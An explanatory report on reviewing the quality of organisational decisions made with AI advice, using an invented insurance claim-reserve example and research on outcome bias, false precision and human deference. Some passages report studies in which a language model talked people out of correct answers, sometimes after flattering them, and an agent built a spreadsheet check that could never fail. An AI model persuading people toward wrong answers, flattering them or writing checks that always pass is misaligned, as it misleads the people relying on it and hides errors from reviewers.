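# Auditing the quality of decisions made with AI advice in organisations

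## How AI advice becomes an organisational decision

An AI advisory tool gives a person a recommendation or an estimate and leaves the final decision to them. Insurers use such tools to estimate what claims will cost, and lenders use them to score the risk of default. Other organisations use them to forecast demand, suggest prices or cost a project. A member of staff sees the tool's output, decides how much weight to give it, and commits the organisation to a course of action. A decision review systematically checks whether the decisions staff made with a tool's advice were good ones. A secure computer system and an accurate model do not guarantee good decisions, because staff choose how to use the advice.

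The best figures on AI adoption come from finance, though none is specific to advisory tools. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of UK financial firms were using AI. According to The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk*, 55% of the uses in that survey involved some automated decision-making, but only about 2% were fully autonomous. Those figures are two years old. EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority, covered 347 European insurers in its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage.

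### Advice and automation

When an AI tool only advises, a person decides what to do with its output. In a fully automated decision, a fixed rule determines what happens based on the model's output. Joel Raedeke of the claims company Crawford, in Insurance Journal's *Nine Claims Trends to Watch Through the Rest of 2026* (2026), predicts that some simple claims will be approved without a human adjuster.

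Under UK law, whether a decision counts as solely automated depends on what the person involved does. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Draft guidance from the ICO, the data protection regulator, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) (ADM is automated decision-making), says the person should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the authority to change the result before it takes effect. This applies to every decision, so occasional spot checks are not enough. The guidance was still unfinished in November 2026, when the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed its AI and automated-decision guidance as forthcoming. The rules cover only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people, so an insurer's internal cost estimate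 would probably fall outside them. The test is still useful in such cases because it is based on what people do, regardless of how the software is labelled.

Calling a tool "decision support" can be misleading. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers in its review of recruitment tools said they used them for decision support, but the evidence suggested otherwise. In one case study, a tool marks candidates red, amber or green. A manager who has been trained to review every score studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. The same manager can therefore use a tool as advice in some cases and let it determine the outcome in others, so a decision review has to establish early on which cases a person decided.

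### One claim from data to outcome

In an invented example, a claims handler at an insurer opens a new claim and has to record a case reserve. *Case reserves*, from the industry wiki Insurer Brain, defines this as the handler's best estimate of what the claim will ultimately cost to settle. The handler reads the file for the extent of the damage, any injuries and what the policy covers, and expects the claim to cost £40,000.

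The tool's input data are whatever someone has entered in the fields that the model uses. A telephone call with a repairer may have shaped the handler's figure without being recorded in those fields. The model also uses patterns from thousands of past claims that the handler never saw. It computes an output of £48,400.

That output is a prediction, not yet a decision. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with a bank. A model trained on past customers' repayment records gives each new applicant a probability of repayment. A further step uses that probability, with any other relevant considerations, to grant or refuse the loan. In the claims case, the handler carries out that further step.

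The display can make the model's output look more certain than it is. If the model's own range for this claim runs from £33,000 to £75,000 but the screen shows only £48,400, the handler sees a figure that looks firmer than the model warrants. Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, calls this kind of loss "qualification attrition", in which assumptions and uncertainties drop out as analysis passes from stage to stage, even when nobody makes an obvious error. In Hill's example, advice that holds only under two stated conditions, and with moderate confidence, becomes a flat statement that the analysis has identified the best option. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how often this happens.

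The handler must now judge between two figures £8,400 apart, and settles on £46,300, three-quarters of the way from the first to the second. That may be sensible, since the £40,000 was itself uncertain. A colleague with the same file could easily have started at £50,000. In their book *Noise*, Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test at an insurance company in which different adjusters set payouts for identical claims. *How noisy is your company?* (strategy+business, 2021) reports that the median difference between those payouts was 43%. But the handler could also have reached the same figure out of deference, giving the advice weight because it came from a computer and looked precise, without checking its grounds.

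The action is the handler's entry of £46,300 in the claims system. This amount is added to the other case reserves in the insurer's total loss reserve, which is most insurers' largest liability. The entry is technically an override, a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, although the tool's advice led to most of the change in the handler's estimate.

The outcome is the true cost of the claim, which the insurer learns when the claim settles a year later. Many insurers wait longer. In a bulletin of the Society of Actuaries Research Institute (2026), Yulia Nechay and Ben Zickel of PredicTri point out that the ultimate cost of claims emerges only after years, so most validation of reserves checks whether they are plausible rather than whether they predict well. Plausibility is a weak check because, as Shane Leib remarks in the same bulletin, a reserve can be wrong without looking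 absurd.

Each step can fail in its own way. Input data may be missing, out of date or miscoded. The output may be wrong for an unusual kind of claim even if the model does well on average, and the display may hide a range, a warning or the age of the data. At the judgement step, the handler may accept a bad figure or reject a good one. At the action step, the handler may mistype the figure, or keep it just below the level that needs a manager's approval. At the last step, the insurer may log the final cost late, against the wrong claim, or never. A failure at one step does not always carry over to the next. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a child-welfare screening tool that had produced wrong scores while in use. The call workers changed their behaviour when the tool was introduced, but they followed it only in part. Inspecting only the scores would have missed how the workers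 affected the result.

### Accuracy, quality, outcome and procedure

People often run together four different things when they ask whether a decision "worked".

| | Question | In the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Output accuracy | How close do the tool's outputs come to what turns out to be true? | The gap between £48,400 and the true cost, taken together with the gaps on many other claims |
| Decision quality | How good was the choice in expectation, given what the handler could know at the time? | Whether £46,300 was a sensible figure on the day, given the file, the advice and the tool's past performance on similar claims |
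| Outcome | What happened in this case? | The true cost, and how far £46,300 was from it |
| Compliance with procedure | Did the handler follow the required steps? | Whether the handler opened the estimate, entered a reason and obtained any approval needed |

A tool's accuracy does not determine the quality of the decisions made with it. Handlers can waste an accurate tool by overriding it on the wrong claims, and they can make good decisions with a mediocre one if they catch its errors. Nor does following procedure ensure a good decision, since a manager who only glances at candidates marked red may still have completed every field on the form. Hill therefore warns against judging a decision solely by whether it succeeded, which depends partly on luck, or by whether it followed procedure, which can coexist with failure.

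The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport leaders, uses a wider definition of a good decision, which includes fit with the organisation's values, practicality and readiness to change course as well as factual soundness. The first three criteria matter a good deal in hiring decisions. The aim of a case reserve is narrow enough that expected error, in pounds, covers most of it.

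Of these, outcome is the most likely to mislead. Suppose the claim finally costs £41,000. The handler's first figure would have been £1,000 out and the recorded one is £5,300 out, so the advice seems to have done harm. If the claim costs £52,000 instead, the first figure would have been £12,000 out and the recorded one is only £5,700 out, so the advice seems to have helped. The advice seems helpful whenever the final cost is above £43,150, which is halfway between the two figures. But the handler did the same thing on the same evidence in both cases.

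### Why a single outcome proves little

A choice between two actions makes the part played by luck easier to calculate. Suppose a claimant offers to settle for £46,000. If the insurer contests the claim, it has a 70% chance of paying £30,000 and a 30% chance of paying £70,000, and nobody can know more than that on the day. The expected cost of contesting is

0.7 × £30,000 + 0.3 × £70,000 = £42,000.

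Contesting is therefore the better decision, and saves £4,000 on average. In three cases out of ten, it still leads to a bill £24,000 higher than the offer.

If the claimant asks for only £38,000 and the odds are unchanged, contesting becomes the bad decision, because it costs £4,000 more on average than accepting. Yet in seven cases out of ten the insurer pays £30,000, and the handler appears to have saved £8,000. A manager who counted how often contesting beat the offer would find a 70% success rate for both the good policy and the bad one, because the count ignores how much each outcome saves or loses.

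Over enough cases, the financial results begin to show whether a policy is sound. If the insurer contests every claim like the £46,000 one, the chance of an overall loss is 30% after one claim, about 15% after ten and about 1% after a hundred. These figures assume that the claims are independent and that the reviewer knows the odds. A court ruling that raised awards across the board would affect every claim, so a hundred claims would provide only as much information as a far smaller number of independent ones. A real reviewer would also have to estimate the odds from comparable cases, which requires even more cases.

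Reviewers find it hard to ignore results when they judge a decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions, including the relevant probabilities, and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking on a scale from −3 to 3. In one pair of cases, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The mean rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died, although the physician had the same information in both cases. Across all matched pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success than after a failure. The sample was small, but each student rated both versions of every case, and many remembered and repeated their earlier answer, which would tend to shrink the effect.

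Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be evidence of how good a decision was. A reviewer who does not know what the decision-maker knew can reasonably take a bad result as a hint that something was wrong. Results can also correct beliefs about the odds, but only over a series of similar decisions. The hint matters less once the organisation keeps a decision record, which stores the person's own first judgement, the advice, the final choice, the reason and the outcome for each decision. The reviewer can then look up much of what they would otherwise have to guess.

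ELITE Leadership Institute's *What's a Good Decision?* (2016) also points out that managers see the result of the option they chose but usually cannot see the result of the one they rejected. An insurer that accepts an offer never finds out what contesting the claim would have cost, although one that contests the claim does know the offer it turned down. Case reserves are easier to review because the final cost can be compared with all three figures (£40,000, £46,300 and £48,400), provided that the recorded reserve does not itself influence what the insurer agrees to pay.

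### What a decision review examines

Before launch, an organisation normally validates a model by testing its predictions on data the model has not seen. Nechay and Zickel recommend this for reserving, with tests that hold back whole blocks of future claims development. This measures the accuracy of the model's output, but it cannot measure what handlers will do with the figures, because no handler has seen one yet. A decision review takes place after launch and examines the handler and the tool together on live claims.

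A financial audit also differs in purpose, because it checks whether the insurer's accounts are materially right. A reserve that is £6,000 too high can offset another that is £6,000 too low, so the total may pass even if many of the individual figures were poor. The auditor also does not need to ask whether the handlers would have done better without the tool. Security monitoring, which covers access, data flows and attacks, does not show this either.

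*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting an AI-generated report on one patient, from systemic oversight, which covers many tasks and may lead to changes in the model, people's roles or how work is organised. A third layer enforces regulations and contracts. The handler who adjusts £48,400 is doing something close to real-time oversight. Decision review is part of systemic oversight, and its findings may call for action from the tool owner, who is accountable for the tool's fitness for use, or from the decision owner, who is accountable for the decision.

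To see how the tool's advice changed the reserve, a reviewer needs the handler's first estimate of £40,000. A claims system needs only the final reserve, and the tool's log may preserve the recommendation, but the first estimate is lost unless someone arranges to store it before the advice appears. A reviewer who has only the recommendation of £48,400 and the final reserve of £46,300 will conclude that the handler trimmed the tool's estimate by £2,100. If the first estimate was kept, the reviewer can also see that the handler raised it by £6,300 on the tool's advice, and can ask whether that was wise.

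## How AI tools produce numbers that look right and are wrong

Whether the handler was wise to add £6,300 on the tool's advice depends partly on how the tool produced the figure of £48,400. It could have come from a statistical model, a language model that wrote it as text, or a language model that wrote and ran code. The figure would look the same on screen each time, but the handler would have very different grounds for judging how wrong it might be.

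### Three routes to one figure

A statistical model applies a formula that an analyst has fitted to past claims. The analyst can test it on settled claims held back from the fitting to see how far its outputs miss the true costs. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) describes conformal prediction, a way to turn those misses into a range. The analyst first gives each held-back claim a rough range and records how far the true cost fell outside it, counting a cost inside the range as a negative distance. With 99 held-back claims and a target of 90%, the analyst takes the 90th smallest distance and widens every new range by that amount at each end. If the distance is £6,000, a rough range of £39,000 to £69,000 becomes £33,000 to £75,000. On average, at least 90% of new claims should then fall inside their ranges, however poor the rough ranges were. This holds only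 if new claims resemble the held-back ones, so it could fail after a change in the law.

A language model that writes the number directly reads the claim file and generates "£48,400" as text, without calculating how far off that figure might be. If the handler asks for a range or a confidence level, the model generates that as text too. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that such a model has learned how people express confidence, which differs from how often they are right. An organisation can still estimate the error itself by applying the conformal method to the tool's past figures and the true costs. Epstein and colleagues applied the method to small models of the time, using order-of-magnitude questions. It raised the share of the models' "99%" ranges that contained the true answer from about 65% to close to 99%.

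When a language model writes code or a database query, an ordinary program does the calculation, so the arithmetic is dependable. The code may also print a standard error, but this is valid only if the code used the right data and method, and it does not cover the chance that the code answered a different question from the one asked. Developers can measure that chance on test questions with known answers. Live questions from staff have no reference answer, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out for database queries. *Fail Loudly* (2026) calls plausible but incorrect outputs with no sign of failure "silent errors", and found them even in an agent that repeatedly checked its own work.

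### Where the errors enter

Any of these tools can start from stale or wrong input. Suppose a repairer quotes £22,000 in March, then raises the quote to £29,000 in June after finding rot. If nobody updates the field the tool uses, its estimate starts from a figure £7,000 too low. Tools that search for their own inputs can make a similar mistake. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) found that several models gave more weight to a specific but unofficial report than to a newer official statement.

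Units and periods cause larger errors. A rise in unemployment from 5% to 6% is one percentage point, or 20%, and code that returns 20 when the answer should be 1 will still run. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (Necula, 2026) found that wrong units were among the most common errors that remained once the model had a description of the data. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI agents built spreadsheets that paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. For a salary of £3,000 a month, that turns an annual cost of £36,000 into £72,000. In another task, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million when asked for the change in it, which was 26.4 million.

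Sometimes a question has two reasonable readings and the tool picks one without showing which. *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) gives the example of "revenue" in a company that defines two revenue metrics. If sales are £5.0 million before refunds and £4.4 million after, a 10% commission is either £500,000 or £440,000. The hidden choice can also be technical. In a case from *Grading the Grader* (2026), an agent's code ran without errors and returned a probability of 0.006, but the reference answer was 0.012. The code used a one-sided statistical test, and a two-sided test would have given about double.

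A formula also gives an answer for inputs far outside the data it was fitted to. Suppose an insurer fits a model to houses between 60 and 250 square metres and finds that repair costs rise by about £150 per square metre. The model estimates £135,000 for a manor house of 900 square metres, although no past claim involved a building of that size or a roof of that kind. Poeltl and colleagues describe an agent that let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made its estimate of the market about 50 times too large.

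Language models can invent the figures used in a calculation. A model might cite a trade index for a rebuilding cost of £2,150 per square metre when no index contains that number. If the real rate is £1,800, the estimate for a 120-square-metre house will be £258,000 instead of £216,000. The multiplication is right, and the reference to an index makes the figure look checked. Invented fees and rates already concern the US bank supervisor, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026).

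Finally, an AI tool can give different answers to the same question. If two handlers submit the same file and receive estimates of £48,400 and £43,900, at least one estimate must be wrong by £2,250 or more, whatever the claim turns out to cost.

### Correct arithmetic on a wrong assumption

Suppose a language model produced the £48,400 with code. The code took £40,000 as the cost of repairs at today's prices, and assumed that the claim would settle in two years and that repair costs would rise by 10% a year:

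£40,000 × 1.10 × 1.10 = £48,400.

A reviewer could redo this on paper and find nothing wrong. Other assumptions give other figures that are just as exact.

| Annual rise in repair costs | Settles in 1 year | Settles in 2 years | Settles in 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | £41,600 | £43,264 | £44,995 |
| 7% | £42,800 | £45,796 | £49,002 |
| 10% | £44,000 | £48,400 | £53,240 |

Choosing between the cells requires evidence about repair prices and settlement times. If costs rise by 4% and the claim settles in a year, £48,400 is £6,800 too high, and calculating to more decimal places would not reduce that error.

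Automatic checks often rely on the assumption they are supposed to test. Poeltl and colleagues describe a workbook in which an agent running GPT-6 Astra set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years. An average always lies within that range, so the check could never fail. In dozens of workbooks from several agents, the main error flag could show "OK" even when some of the checks behind it had broken.

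More capable models still have this problem, because they mainly reduce errors of a different kind. Among the 12 agents running Claude and GPT models that Poeltl and colleagues tested, 85% of the numerically wrong attempts came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, and only 13% from mistakes in building or delivering the workbook. For the eight agents on other models, the shares were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building mistakes but no fewer misreadings or errors of judgement. *CODA-BENCH* (2026), which analysed 200 failures by agents that write code, found that only 6.5% of GPT-5.5's were crashes, timeouts and similar faults, which a user would probably notice. Another 44% were errors in the analysis code, and 33% were failures to find the right data.

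### False precision

The statistical model's own range for the claim ran from £33,000 to £75,000. Allowing a little for what the model leaves out, suppose the plausible range is £30,000 to £75,000. The last digits of £48,400 then carry no useful information about the cost of the claim. If the range is meant to cover 90% of cases, its width implies a typical error of roughly £13,700. Suppose the tool's estimate is right on average and someone rounds it to £50,000. The typical error becomes

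√(13,700² + 1,600²) ≈ £13,790,

so removing the last digits costs about £90 of accuracy on an error of nearly £14,000. Keeping them may cost more if they make people trust the figure more than they should.

The organisation can display "about £50,000, probably between £30,000 and £75,000" and store the unrounded figure so that someone can reproduce the calculation. Some models already answer in this form. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) shows GPT-5.1 forecasting Montreal's 2027 population as about 4.76 million and adding, unprompted, a plausible range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. However, many ranges are too narrow to be useful.

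### Exposing the spread

A handler can learn something about a tool's uncertainty by asking again. Suppose ten fresh runs on the same claim return figures between £47,900 and £49,000. They agree closely because they all used 10% inflation for two years. Varying the inflation rate and the settlement date, as in the table, gives anything from £41,600 to £53,240. Changing the wording from "what will this claim cost?" to "what should we reserve for this claim?" gives £52,000, because the second question can imply a safety margin.

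Averaging those runs would not help much either. The average squared error of repeated estimates is the square of their shared error plus the variance between runs. If the claim costs £42,000 and the runs centre on £48,400 with a standard deviation of £300, a single run is typically off by √(6,400² + 300²), or about £6,407. The average of a thousand runs would still be off by about £6,400.

How much a tool's output varies between repeated runs depends on the task. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) generated three forecasts for each of 6,075 survey responses and found that about 96% of the variance lay between responses, with very little between repeated calls. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Quantum Mechanics* (2026) ran models three times at a setting meant to make their output repeatable, but results still varied, most of all on numerical tasks. Only GPT-5 showed no variation, and it still got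 a fifth of the 20 tasks wrong every time.

Rerunning an identical prompt also doesn't show how the output changes with what people type. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) makes this point about AI financial advice. A client's answers about risk tolerance contain error, which can carry through to the recommendation. The paper also cites earlier findings that models give inconsistent answers to paraphrased prompts and respond to features of a prompt that should not matter.

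Different models can give very different scores to the same text. In *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026), seven models from different developers scored 1,946 earnings calls by large US companies on 13 measures that researchers commonly extract from company disclosures. The average correlation between two models' scores was 0.52, and the text accounted for only about a third of the variation in a typical score. For some measures, researchers could have reported a positive effect on share prices, a negative effect or none, depending only on which model they used.

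Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, drawing 50 answers per question in each run. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every comparison, but only weakly. Models from different companies also shared some of their wrong answers. The study tested 2025-era models on exam questions, so its results may not hold for cost estimates, but *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found the same pattern in software. When a coding agent failed a task without any warning, its repeated attempts contained nearly identical wrong fixes, which suggests that it misread the task in the same way each time. A second model that agrees with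 £48,400 may be relying on the same mistaken inflation rate.

### How accurate current models are

AI systems have become very good at forecasting whether events will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically level with the best human forecasters, although the human forecasts dated from 2024 and the comparison relied on extrapolation. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time in September 2026.

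Two models can be equally accurate but differ in calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Wang and colleagues gave eight models 287 yes-or-no questions about events after 1 July 2026, and let them research only what was public before that date. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 were almost equally accurate, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was about 6 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Claude Opus 5.5. The leading agents roughly matched the prediction market Polymarket on the 54 questions that allowed a comparison. But on 76 of the 287 questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without research.

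A price recommendation needs a conditional forecast, such as how sales will change if the company charges £20. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that models did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that the institute is working on a better measure.

The evidence on amounts is older and less favourable. Qin and Andriushchenko tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical forecasts, let them search a news archive, and asked for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The ranges contained it 61.5% to 79.1% of the time, depending on the model. For most models, the figure was over 80% when the true value was between 1 and 10, but under 65% when it was above 100,000. When the request left out the confidence level, the share of GPT-5.4's ranges that contained the true value fell from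 75% to 68%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same developer, so the shortfall has probably narrowed since. Six months earlier, *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) had found that models' estimates of statistics on pay, company funding and health were about as accurate as estimates based on five randomly drawn cases.

Poeltl and colleagues gave more than 20 AI agents 101 tasks that required building a financial model from scratch in a spreadsheet. The best agent got the numbers right on 59% of tasks of medium difficulty or above, and on 45% of the hardest group. One wrong answer failed the whole task, and one task had 130 questions. An organisation that uses a single figure from a workbook would therefore face a lower chance of error than these results suggest.

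Necula's test is closer to an everyday query. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote code to answer 30 questions from official European statistics, in 360 runs under four sets of conditions. When the model had only the question, the name of the dataset and the required output format, 65% of the answers from code that ran successfully were wrong. A description of the dataset's codes and units cut that to 33%, and allowing up to three attempts cut it to between 21% and 23%. Giving the model error messages produced the same number of exactly correct answers as repeating the request. Some apparent model errors in an earlier version of the test came from an incomplete request, which did not specify how the answer should present units and rankings. This lowered the measured success rate by 23 percentage points in one condition.

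## Why people defer to numerical advice

The handler in the running example had good reason to hesitate over £48,400, since the model's range ran from £33,000 to £75,000, but still moved from £40,000 to £46,300. People may defer like this because they believe a machine is impartial, take a precise figure as a sign of knowledge, find a fluent explanation persuasive, or never find out how often the advice is wrong.

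Each cause leads to a different prediction. If people defer because they think machines are impartial, they should give the same advice more weight when they believe it comes from a machine. If precision matters, rounding the figure should reduce its influence, and if fluency matters, adding an explanation should increase it. If people defer because they lack feedback, they should begin to tell good advisers from bad ones once they see how the advice turned out.

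### Weight of advice

Researchers measure how far someone moves towards a numerical recommendation with the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

For the handler, this is

(£46,300 − £40,000) / (£48,400 − £40,000) = 6,300 / 8,400 = 0.75.

The weight is 0 if a handler keeps the first estimate and 1 if the handler adopts the tool's figure. It can also fall outside that range. A final figure of £50,000 gives 1.19, and a final figure of £39,000, which moves away from the advice, gives −0.12. The weight becomes erratic when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the tool had recommended £40,200 and the handler had rounded up to £40,500, the weight would be 2.5, although the estimate barely changed. Anyone who averages weights over many claims needs a rule for such cases.

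The weight measures how far a person moved toward the advice, but not why. A handler who checked the basis for the tool's advice and one who deferred to it without checking could both score 0.75.

When people choose between two answers, they cannot move partway towards the advice, so researchers instead measure the reliance level. This is the share of cases in which a person adopts a recommendation that differs from their own answer.

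### Belief that a machine is impartial

Officials can be drawn to numbers for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials favour rules and figures when outsiders can challenge their judgement. He illustrates this in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity* (1996) with the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936, the law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before the project could go ahead. Electricity companies and railways that disliked its projects sent representatives to hearings to attack the figures. A rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, used its own method, and the two reached contradictory results for a dam on the Kings River in California, which they fought over in public for more than a decade. Uniform methods seemed the only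 way to avoid another such fight, although they reduced the agencies' independence.

American accountants had a similar experience in the 1920s and 1930s, when some of their leaders argued that the public would do better to rely on professional judgement than on standardised figures. Regulators disagreed and largely won. Porter calls quantification "a technology of distance" because it lets strangers accept a result without having to trust the person who produced it.

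A claims handler is in a comparable position. If the tool's £48,400 turns out badly wrong, a handler who entered it can show a manager where it came from, while one who kept £40,000 can point only to their own reading of the file. The handler may therefore follow the tool without believing that it is right or even impartial. Porter's evidence is historical and concerns institutions, so it cannot show how much weight one person gives to one figure. The Corps also had opponents who made it explain its sampling methods and its assumptions about interest rates. Many users of AI tools have no such opponents, so a figure can protect them without anyone scrutinising it in that way.

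Experiments give little support to the idea that people defer to advice simply because it comes from a machine. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, showed 285 US adults personal finance advice written in the style of an AI assistant, a financial planner or a member of an online forum. The facts, figures and recommendation stayed the same. Some participants saw a correct source label, some a false one and some none. They rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, including trust and willingness to rely on the advice. The AI-style text was rated almost half a standard deviation higher for overall quality when it was labelled as a human expert's than when it had no label. Participants reported what they would do rather than making real financial decisions, but their answers suggest more deference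 to experts than to machines.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an adviser and could then change their answers. In the last experiment, the adviser was either a language model or another participant, and the people taking the advice were not told which. Those with a human adviser could not tell, and about half thought they were talking to an AI. The adviser persuaded 51% of one group and 47% of the other, a difference that chance could easily explain. Believing that the adviser was a machine had no detectable effect on whether people were persuaded.

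Earlier research, summarised in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026), seemed to point in two directions. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) described "algorithm aversion", in which people discounted an algorithm's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes, even when it still did better than the human alternative. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) described "algorithm appreciation", in which lay people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than equivalent advice from a person.

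Both findings can be true, because people's opinion of an algorithm depends on what they have seen it do. Someone who has never seen it fail may think highly of it at first. A visible mistake then lowers that opinion, sometimes too far. Suppose a tool's estimates of claim costs are off by £10,000 on average and a handler's are off by £14,000. A handler who abandons the tool after one £30,000 error will do worse on later claims. Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on language models from the first question, and relied on them less only when feedback exposed errors.

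### Precision read as a sign of knowledge

A builder who quotes "£48,400" seems to have measured the job, while one who says "about £50,000" seems to be guessing. This inference is reasonable if people give exact figures only when they have grounds for them. It fails for software, which prints every digit of a calculation even when the inputs don't justify that precision.

The closest evidence is a study by Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), described by Jones and colleagues, in which people guessed the years of historical events and received advice as a best estimate with a range around it. Participants learned to distinguish better advisers from worse ones even though nobody told them the right answers. Yaniv and Kleinberger suggested three ways participants could have done this. They could have inferred from a very wide range, such as 1100 to 2020, that the adviser had little idea. They could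 have recognised that a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US constitution was absurd because they knew roughly when the country was founded. They could also have thought an adviser who guessed 1778 seemed competent because the date fit what they half remembered.

These findings about numerical advice suggest that a tool that hides its range also hides a cue that people can use. But Yaniv and Kleinberger proposed the cues as explanations and did not test each one separately. Neither they, Jones and colleagues nor Kapadia and colleagues compared a round figure with an exact one, so their results do not show how much of the handler's £6,300 came from the last three digits of £48,400.

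An insurer could test this by recording a first estimate from each handler on similar claims, then showing some handlers £48,400 and others "about £50,000". It would need to compare weights of advice rather than final reserves, because the rounded advice is higher. A handler who moves from £40,000 to £46,300 has a weight of 0.75 if the advice was £48,400, but 0.63 if it was £50,000.

### Fluent persuasion

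The third experiment by Jones and colleagues shows what an explanation adds to a bare answer. Its 420 undergraduate participants first answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, then received advice on five of them. Some discussed the questions with a language model, and the others saw only a line stating which answer was supposedly correct. The last of the five questions was one that the participant had answered correctly with high confidence (95% on average), and the advice on it always favoured the wrong answer. On that question, 42% of participants who had the conversation gave up their correct answer, compared with 17% of those who saw only the line.

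Language models also argued more effectively than people. In the fourth experiment, participants ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of conversations and with a human adviser in 65%. When the adviser disagreed with the participant on the first question, before it had any track record, the figures were 83% and 50%. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human advisers' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the human advisers. Across the experiments, participants were more likely to agree with the model later if its opening message flattered them. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so it may not have caused the agreement. People who rated themselves as more expert in a subject were no better at resisting persuasion.

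Conversation also gave people some chance to notice a bad argument. In the third experiment, the model persuaded 81% of the participants it disagreed with when it was right and 48% when it was wrong, counting only the earlier questions and participants who received no feedback. One-line hints were no more persuasive when they were right. In an analysis of all four experiments, the advantage of correct advice was about 17 percentage points among people who were 90% sure of their first answer. It was close to zero among people who were 50% sure, and people probably consult a tool most often when they are unsure.

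These findings concern advice in general, because a choice between two answers does not allow a partial shift, such as moving from £40,000 to £46,300. They still suggest that the way a tool presents its estimate matters. A statistical model that displays £48,400 resembles the one-line hint, while a language model that adds three paragraphs about repair inflation and answers the handler's objections is closer to the conversation. If the results carry over to numerical estimates, handlers would move further towards the same figure when it came from the language model, even if its explanation were wrong.

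### Lack of feedback

Jones and colleagues also tested whether people learn which advisers to trust. On the first four questions, the adviser either always argued for the right answer or always argued for the wrong one. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each question. For the last question in the third experiment, the table gives the share of participants who gave up a correct answer for the adviser's wrong one.

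| | Adviser right on all four earlier questions | Adviser wrong on all four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, people clearly distinguished a good adviser from a bad one. Without it, they followed the bad adviser slightly more often (48% against 38%), but the difference could be due to chance, so the safest reading is that they learned nothing useful about the adviser. Feedback also had a drawback, because participants had come to trust the helpful adviser and its first wrong answer misled two-thirds of them.

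The first two experiments showed the same pattern on the questions participants were least sure about. In the first, 123 people received feedback. On the last question, the previously helpful adviser persuaded 95% of them, an adviser that had been right half the time persuaded 80%, and the consistently wrong one still persuaded 61%. In the second, 128 people received no feedback, and the corresponding figures were 90%, 88% and 89%.

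People sometimes noticed that an adviser was unreliable and followed it anyway. Participants in the first experiment rated the consistently wrong adviser 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet most adopted its last answer. In the second, participants correctly judged that the unhelpful adviser had made more errors than the helpful one, but this did not change how often they followed it. An insurer that surveys its handlers about their trust in a tool could therefore be reassured by sceptical answers from people who accept most of the tool's figures.

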